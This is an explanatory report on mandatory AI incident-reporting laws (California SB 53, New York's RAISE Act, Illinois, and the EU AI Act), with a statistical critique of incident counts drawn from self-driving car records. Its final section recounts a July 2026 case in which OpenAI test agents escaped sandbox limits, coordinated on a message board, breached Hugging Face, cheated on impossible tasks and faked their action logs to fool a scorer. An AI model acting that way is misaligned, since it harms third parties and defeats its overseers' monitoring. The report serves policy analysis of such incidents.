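# What jurisdiction-limited mandatory transparency reveals and hides about AI harms

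## What must AI companies report, and to whom?

Mandatory transparency is regulation that requires companies to disclose information but otherwise leaves most of their conduct alone. For example, listed firms must publish audited accounts, and factories in many countries must report the chemicals they release. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that apply this approach to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Each law contains one or more disclosure duties, which are legal obligations to give specified information to a government body, the public or both.

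The argument for these duties starts from the fact that AI companies usually hold the evidence. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gets into a network without authorization, the logs are usually on the company's own servers. Everyone else depends on a victim complaining, a journalist investigating or a company volunteering the information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed. The report presents California's law as a partial solution because the law makes companies, which hold much of the expertise, disclose what they know and gives public bodies the job of checking it.

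Each of these laws applies only to certain companies, kinds of event and places, and whatever falls outside that scope does not appear in the official record. A count of AI harm based on that record will therefore be wrong, possibly by a lot.

### Incidents, use and risk

AI companies can face three kinds of reporting. One is incident reporting, which covers events that have already happened. Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident arose from internal use. Internal use means the developer's use of its own models within the company, including unreleased ones.

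Usage reporting covers ordinary operation, such as how many miles the cars drove, how many conversations people had with the chatbot and what they wanted from it. Risk reporting is about harm that may never happen, so the company describes what its models might be able to do, how it tested for that and what precautions it takes.

These disclosures can be made public or kept in a government file, and for an outsider that matters at least as much as what they contain. The American state laws mostly make risk documents public and keep incident reports secret. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes in reports through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which offers developers and members of the public a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers use the same channel to submit periodic summaries of the risks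 from internal use.

The state laws require companies to report almost nothing about usage. In New York, the transparency report for a new model must list its intended uses, languages, types of output and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include the number of users or what they do with the model.

### The laws as of December 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York and Illinois followed with laws that closely resemble it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and defends starting with transparency, on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive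 rules to keep up.

All three states use the same two reporting thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must then report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report for each new model. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the year before, it is a "large frontier developer". Large developers have substantial further duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and providing a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

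The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs inside a medical device, regardless of computing power. Both articles use the term "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

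| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or designation by the Commission | No size threshold; the system's purpose decides |
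| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
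| What becomes public | Frameworks and transparency reports; anonymized yearly incident summary from 2027 | Same, with the summary from 2028 | Same, with the summary from 2029; also redacted audit reports | No incident reports | No incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National rules; same ceiling as Article 55 for a provider's main duties |
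| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Probably December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot gain time by putting off its own conclusion. The California wording seems to leave more room for argument about when discovery happened.

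New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would break the law by not reporting an incident, and would owe no civil penalty. The fines for large developers are small. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and the EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least fifteen times as high.

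Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit checks compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would learn of unreported incidents only indirectly, through the developer's own written procedures for identifying and handling them.

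All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so citizens can't read them. State leaders receive a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated information, which leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the first summary is not due before January 2027. Companies may also redact their public documents on similar grounds, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

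### Postponement in Europe, preemption in Washington

Two developments in 2026 could have changed these requirements. One was Europe's Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 8, 2026 that amended the AI Act and delayed many duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists the reporting and systemic-risk obligations for general-purpose models among the parts of the Act that keep their original timetable, so Article 55 applies now.

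It is less clear whether Article 73 was postponed with the other high-risk duties. One could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is in the Act's chapter on post-market monitoring, apart from the design requirements that the delay mainly targeted. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, included incident reporting among the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponement as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers little until that framework takes effect. The reporting duty therefore probably has no practical force before December 2027.

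The Omnibus changed where some reports will go. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, gets exclusive supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. These systems would include a chatbot from a company that also trained the underlying model.

In the United States the threat to the state laws is preemption, in which a federal statute overrides state rules on the same subject. Congress has considered it repeatedly this year:

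- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, audits and risk assessment, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described.
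- A Senate draft reported in September would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these had become law by the start of autumn. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed the RAISE Act's transparency section as taking effect on January 1, 2027, and in November Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement its law. No federal measure appears to have displaced the state duties.

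California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and Illinois directs its agency to do so. In New York and Illinois, a developer can then comply by meeting the federal standard. New York would still require a copy of each incident report at the same time it is sent to the federal government. Illinois would accept only a federal law that also requires independent audits.

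### From a harmful event to a filed report

Suppose an agency receives 48 incident reports in a year. How much harm does that represent? An event has to pass several hurdles before it becomes a report, and one can write them as a product:

reports filed = harmful events × share within the law's coverage × share detected × share meeting the definition × share of those filed

Each share applies only to the events left after the previous step. In an invented example, AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events. The law covers the company, the model and the place in 60 percent of them, which leaves 600. The companies notice half of those, or 300. One in five of the 300 meets the legal definition of an incident, which leaves 60. The companies file reports on 80 percent of those, or 48 of the original 1,000 events.

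If the companies then install better monitoring and notice every event the law covers, detection doubles and reports rise from 48 to 96, although the amount of harm is unchanged. A newspaper would probably report that AI incidents had doubled. If harmful events also fall by half that year, to 500, the agency receives 48 reports again and sees no improvement. Because the factors multiply, a 10 percent rise in any one of them raises the total by 10 percent, so the agency cannot tell from the total alone which factor changed.

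Working backward is just as error-prone. An analyst who knew all four shares could divide 48 by their product, 0.048, and recover the 1,000 events. But an analyst who assumed that companies notice half of the events, when they notice only a quarter, would put the harm at 1,000 when the true figure was 2,000. Detection is also probably the share that people know least about. Outsiders can make a reasonable estimate of coverage from the text of a law and a list of companies, and a company knows how many qualifying incidents it chose not to file, but nobody, including the company, has a count of the incidents it failed to notice.

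Lawmakers change these factors when they amend a bill, often without describing it that way. The committee analysis of SB 53 lists concessions its sponsors made to calm the opposition. They excluded models below the computing threshold, which lowers coverage. They narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to cases that result in harm, which lowers the share that meets the definition and drops most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last two changes plausibly lower the share of incidents that companies file, though there is no data yet on how much. Each of these amendments would reduce California's incident count without making any AI system safer.

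The model uses one number for each share, although in practice the shares differ between companies and kinds of harm. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Suppose two developers, both fully covered by the law, each have 250 harmful events in a year. The careful one notices 80 percent of them and the careless one 20 percent. With the same definition and filing shares as before, the careful developer files 32 reports and the careless one files 8, so judged by reports alone, the careful developer appears four times as dangerous even though both had the same number of harmful events.

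Incident reports will also lean toward sudden, visible harms. If a model crashes a hospital's computers, people notice the same day, but the harm from bad advice that thousands of people follow a little at a time may never show up as an event.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how much people use the systems. Analysts therefore divide incidents by an exposure denominator, a measure of use such as miles driven or conversations held, to get a rate. If reports rise from 48 to 96 in a year while covered use rises from 6 million conversations to 24 million (invented numbers again), the rate falls from 8 reports per million conversations to 4. The increase in reports is worse for the public if detection held steady, but the lower rate suggests a safer product.

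The denominator also has to count only the conversations the law covers. If those 6 million covered conversations are part of a worldwide total of 10 million, dividing the 48 reports by the worldwide total gives 4.8 per million instead of 8, and the product looks 40 percent safer than the evidence supports. The three state laws provide neither denominator, since they don't require usage figures. New York's new office could fix this for its own state, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements by rule.

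## What does mandatory reporting show that news reports do not?

Researchers can measure what mandatory reporting adds to news coverage by comparing two records of self-driving car accidents. California requires companies that test the cars to report their collisions, and a public database collects accidents from the news. Nobody outside government can yet make the same comparison for the frontier AI laws, because all three states that have them keep incident reports secret.

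### A database made from the news

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before publication. Submitting is voluntary and brings no reward. Most entries are based on press coverage, often several articles about one incident.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents that the database held in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them. The outlets that supplied the most articles were American and British, led by The Guardian with 143. Tesla had the most incidents of any company, 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Tesla may well have the most incidents in reality, but a crash also gets more coverage when the car is a Tesla, and the database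 cannot be used to separate the two explanations. An AI failure that only a Brazilian newspaper covered would be much less likely to be included.

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, whether or not the crash is newsworthy. They must also report how many miles their cars drove themselves each year. The state therefore has both a count of collisions and the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, puts the total at more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

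### Two records of the same technology

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared news reports with mandatory ones to see whether the first could substitute for the second. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which occurred between July 2014 and February 2025 and were documented by 565 reports. More than half of the months in that period had no incident. Press reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, though very late reports raise that average.

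From 2019 onward, the press record shows between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the mandatory record shows between 0 and 22 collisions. If journalists reported a steady fraction of collisions, the two series would rise and fall together, but they barely do. Their correlation is 0.123, which means that one series accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch either. Shifting the press series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at a two-month delay, and that was not statistically significant.

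Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the news could at least show what stage a risk had reached. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology and defined six, from no recorded occurrence, through rapid expansion, to a problem that is rare and under control. They assigned each month to a phase using a formula based on how far that month's count was from the average and whether counts had been rising. They applied the formula to each record separately, then checked how often the phases matched.

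They matched in 15.3 percent of months, or 13 out of 85. Two unrelated records would also match now and then by luck, and given how often each record produced each phase, luck alone should yield 9.7 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible improvement over luck the records achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

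A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa between the press and mandatory records is 0.062, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about the phase in the mandatory record from the phase in the press record.

Cruise, then one of the two companies with the most reported collisions, suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV's record, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press count rose slightly because the story drew so much coverage, though the rise was not statistically significant. The press count alone gave no sign that a large fleet had left the road.

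### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the disagreement comes from how Abraham and colleagues set up the study. They count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but there are only 74. They also give the range of monthly collisions as 0 to 22 while stating that every month had at least one. I would be surprised if these errors changed the overall picture, but the exact figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

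A bigger problem is that the press record had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and the formula labels such months "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the mandatory record got that label, so the two records had to disagree in all 46. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or a third of the time. Chance alone would produce about 21 percent agreement, assuming the mandatory record had its usual mix of phases in those months. The kappa for those months is about 0.15, which is higher than 0.062 but still poor.

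Small counts also lower the correlation. Suppose that collisions average 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that journalists cover one in 15 of them at random (invented numbers, but about the right size). Press reports would then be a fair sample of collisions, but their correlation with the full count would be only about 0.4, because a series that averages 0.6 incidents a month is mostly noise. The actual correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so sparse data probably explain only part of the gap.

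The two records also cover different events. The press incidents come from several jurisdictions and include cases involving Teslas running driver assistance, which a human has to supervise, and a 2017 case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. A company testing self-driving cars in California would not file a collision report for either kind of incident.

The study treats the mandatory count as the truth, but most of what it counts is minor. Companies have reported more than 2,000 self-driving crashes to the federal government since 2021, and by the California State Assembly's figures only 218 of them involved injuries and two involved deaths. News reports that leave out minor crashes don't miss much. The study gives good reason to think news counts are a bad guide to how often these cars hit things, but it doesn't show that the news misses serious harm. When Abraham and colleagues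 read the articles instead of counting them, they could identify Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 without looking at the DMV's data.

### Dividing by miles

Mandatory reports also include mileage, which makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the press record has 39 incidents for the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was essentially flat over those four years, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. Abraham and colleagues concluded that increased driving, rather than increased danger, explains the number of incidents.

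The data are too thin to show whether the rate fell or stayed constant. The downward trend has a p-value of 0.274, which means that if the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent.

The mileage used to calculate the incident rate is also incomplete. It includes only miles driven in California, although some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The rules at the time also required companies to report mileage only for cars on a testing permit. Waymo, which also runs a commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than the study's total for all companies over four years, so the study appears to leave out most commercial driving. If it does, the calculated rate is too high for the later years, and the real rate may have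 fallen faster.

Even a flawed mileage figure is better than what researchers have for most AI. Abraham and colleagues repeated their exercise on 296 deepfake incidents, for which no regulator collects a denominator. They substituted the number of stars (a kind of public bookmark) that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars measure interest in the tools, not how many fakes people made, so the resulting "rate" is a ratio of news coverage to software popularity.

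### Disengagements and stalled cars

Companies testing autonomous cars in California also had to report every disengagement. A disengagement occurred when the technology detected a failure and the autonomous mode shut off, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car without a driver, it occurred when safety required someone to deactivate the system. This definition left a lot to judgment, so a nervous test driver could give a company a worse record than a relaxed one would. A company could also improve its record by testing on empty roads.

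The DMV abolished the disengagement report in new rules of April 28, 2026. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This physical definition leaves much less to the company's judgment. Sudden braking is also a reasonable sign of a near miss, which collision reports do not capture. But the braking reports cover only cars on testing permits, and they exclude roads with lower speed limits.

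The other new reports and crash reports also apply to commercial services. The old rules required crash reports only for test cars, although companies with commercial permits submitted them anyway.

The immobilization reports cover failures that the DMV previously heard about only from social media and the press. A robotaxi that gets stuck in the road hasn't hit anything, so it produced no collision report. Journalists can write about any failure they come across, not just the kinds that the designers of a mandatory form thought to ask about. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold.

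California's newest reporting channel also has a gap. Since January 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency has no obvious way to tell when a company fails to forward one.

### The federal order since 2025

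The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has run a national crash-reporting scheme since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It requires named manufacturers and operators (106 as of May 2026) to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

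A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The window matters because a system can fail and switch itself off just before a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down over a rounding error. A rule that covered only the moment of impact would have classed this as a crash without automation.

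The scheme collects far more than the press does. In the year before June 2026, self-driving companies reported 927 crashes, while Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents in more than ten years of the AI Incident Database. But NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe several ways the 2025 amendment narrowed the duty to report.

| Type of crash | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
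|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Any involvement, within 1 day | Only if a vehicle strikes them, within 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Tow-away | Within 5 days | Within 5 days, self-driving systems only |
| Other self-driving crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
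| Month without crashes | Company confirms it had none | No report |

A crash in which a car on driver assistance has to be towed can now go unreported, provided that no air bag fired, nobody went to the hospital and no vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. So can a crash in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 in damage. Crash totals from before and after June 2025 will therefore show some improvement that comes only from the change in reporting rules. Because the monthly confirmation has ended, a lack of reports from a company can now mean either that it had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

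NHTSA defended these limits in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers public comments. It said that minor collisions rarely lead to useful investigations and that reporting near misses would add to companies' workload. It declined to collect mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. That is a fair description of what the agency needs, but it leaves everyone else with crash counts and no mileage for calculating crash rates. This may change, since NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* quotes the agency as considering a requirement to report fleet sizes and miles traveled.

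A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, lawsuits and unverified allegations, but the order doesn't require companies to search for crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the effect at Ford. The company collected data from its cars to evaluate its BlueCruise driver assistance but had not designed the system to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called.

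The mandatory record partly depends on the informal one, because NHTSA checks police reports, media reports and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. It has rejected proposals for independent verification, saying this would slow reports and add to the burden. The selection effect that makes a careful AI developer look dangerous also applies to manufacturers whose cars send back detailed crash data.

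### Redacted narratives and Cruise's video

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider trying to work out why a car crashed would want these parts most.

Tesla was the only operator of self-driving cars to redact its crash narratives completely, until it released all 17 in 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Most of the crashes were not the system's fault, so the secrecy seems to have worked against Tesla. In at least two crashes, a human operator was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A crash count alone would have led readers to blame the software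 for both.

The release did not cover driver assistance. Electrek found that Tesla still redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla had redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from the federal filings. Reporters could find these cases because Tesla had to file them, but they can learn little from the public versions about whether the software contributed to the deaths.

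Unlike a redaction, an omission is invisible to readers when the account looks complete. Cruise was accused of such an omission after a crash on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging.

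Cruise never got back its permission to run cars without a human operator, and General Motors, its owner, later stopped funding the service. The punishment was so severe partly because the DMV's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit. Two months before the crash, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, the agency had settled for a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. The 2026 rules let it order such cuts, or restrict where and when a company operates.

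Under its frontier AI law, California can only fine developers and has no operating permit to revoke. The fines are small for a large developer, so Cruise's case is probably a weak guide to how candid AI developers will be.

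## Which AI incidents fall outside the legal definitions?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The break-in was the first prominent test of the new state reporting laws, and a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### The July 2026 breakout

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on these models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the training environments. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded an internal software service and caused an outage, but the managers who handled it did not realize what the messages were. Their staff rebuilt the service, which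 happened to erase the agents' message board, and the company resumed testing.

The next tests measured how well the models could hack. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on that message board. It found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

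Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. The news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

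### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares them with what the public knew about the attack in July.

**Access to model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. A company must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including changing or copying them, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so this category did not apply. It also would not cover the theft of a company's best model unless somebody was hurt as a result.

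**Catastrophic harm** means harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack matched the types of event the statute lists, which include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it fell far short of the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A company must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define loss of control, which could lead to long disputes in other cases. This incident injured no one, so the company doesn't have to report it under this provision, however the term is defined.

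The last category, **deception**, requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". People tend to forget this category. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the briefing paper for the August hearing, describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only category that might have applied to the event on the agenda.

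Arnold and Llerena thought the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR published evidence on this a month later. The agents wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read the records of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they researched ways to fake, edit or delete those records. They worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one that ran. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained such fakes, all on a small scale.

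The case for deception is stronger now than it was in July. OpenAI ran the test, and a false record would mislead any OpenAI employee who relied on it, even if the agents were trying to fool a scorer and a scorer isn't one of the developer's controls.

Sources also disagree about whether the evaluation exception applies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. The exception also can't cover what the agents did during training in May and June, though a company would have to report those episodes only if they met the other conditions.

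Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do, and a break-in with no injuries and limited financial cost falls far short of 50 casualties. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' capabilities now make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also called it a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

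OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring for customers, but the statute covers risks from developing a model or using it internally, so a safer public product isn't enough to show that risk hasn't increased under the law. The law also sets no baseline for measuring an increase. A company could probably argue in good faith either that the risk increased or that it didn't.

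The timing makes the deception category even harder to apply. Fifteen days from July 20 is August 4, when METR's investigators were between visits to OpenAI. They published the evidence about faked records on August 26, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. Arnold and Llerena complain that incident reports should produce this kind of information, but that the law makes the duty to report depend on already having it.

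Snow's answer was an agency's opinion, and a court could disagree. Cal OES has since defended a narrow reading of SB 53, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean the law to cover every security breach at an AI company.

### The European definition applied to the same facts

No EU authority appears to have ruled on the July attack, so what follows is analysis. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set the EU's definition of a serious incident beside California's. An event counts in the EU if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

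- Death or serious harm to health: nobody has reported any.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: this seems unlikely. Hugging Face is important to programmers, but it is not a power grid, and it contained the intrusion.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights: this is possible. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and if those held personal data, there may have been a breach of data protection law. The definition sets no minimum severity for this result.
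- Serious harm to property or the environment: this is arguable. The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials, and the definition gives no figure for how much damage is "serious".

An incident therefore needs to cause much less damage to meet the EU's definition than to meet the American states' definitions. But the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part, but its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which gives regulators some basis for applying the Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is broader than the Act's definition, because it sets signatories a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

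Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition depends mainly on harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses, while California's deception category can apply before any harm. Each definition therefore excludes events that the other would cover. The table applies both definitions to four simplified cases, assuming in each that the law covers the company and the model.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
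|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user dies | Probably not, unless this counts as loss of control | Yes, if the chatbot contributed to the death |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No, unless it causes catastrophic damage | Only if the theft counts as serious harm to property |
| An agent breaks into another company without deceiving its developer, and nobody is hurt | No, unless it causes catastrophic damage | Depends on the damage and the data |
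| An agent deceives its developer's monitors during ordinary internal use, and does no harm | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

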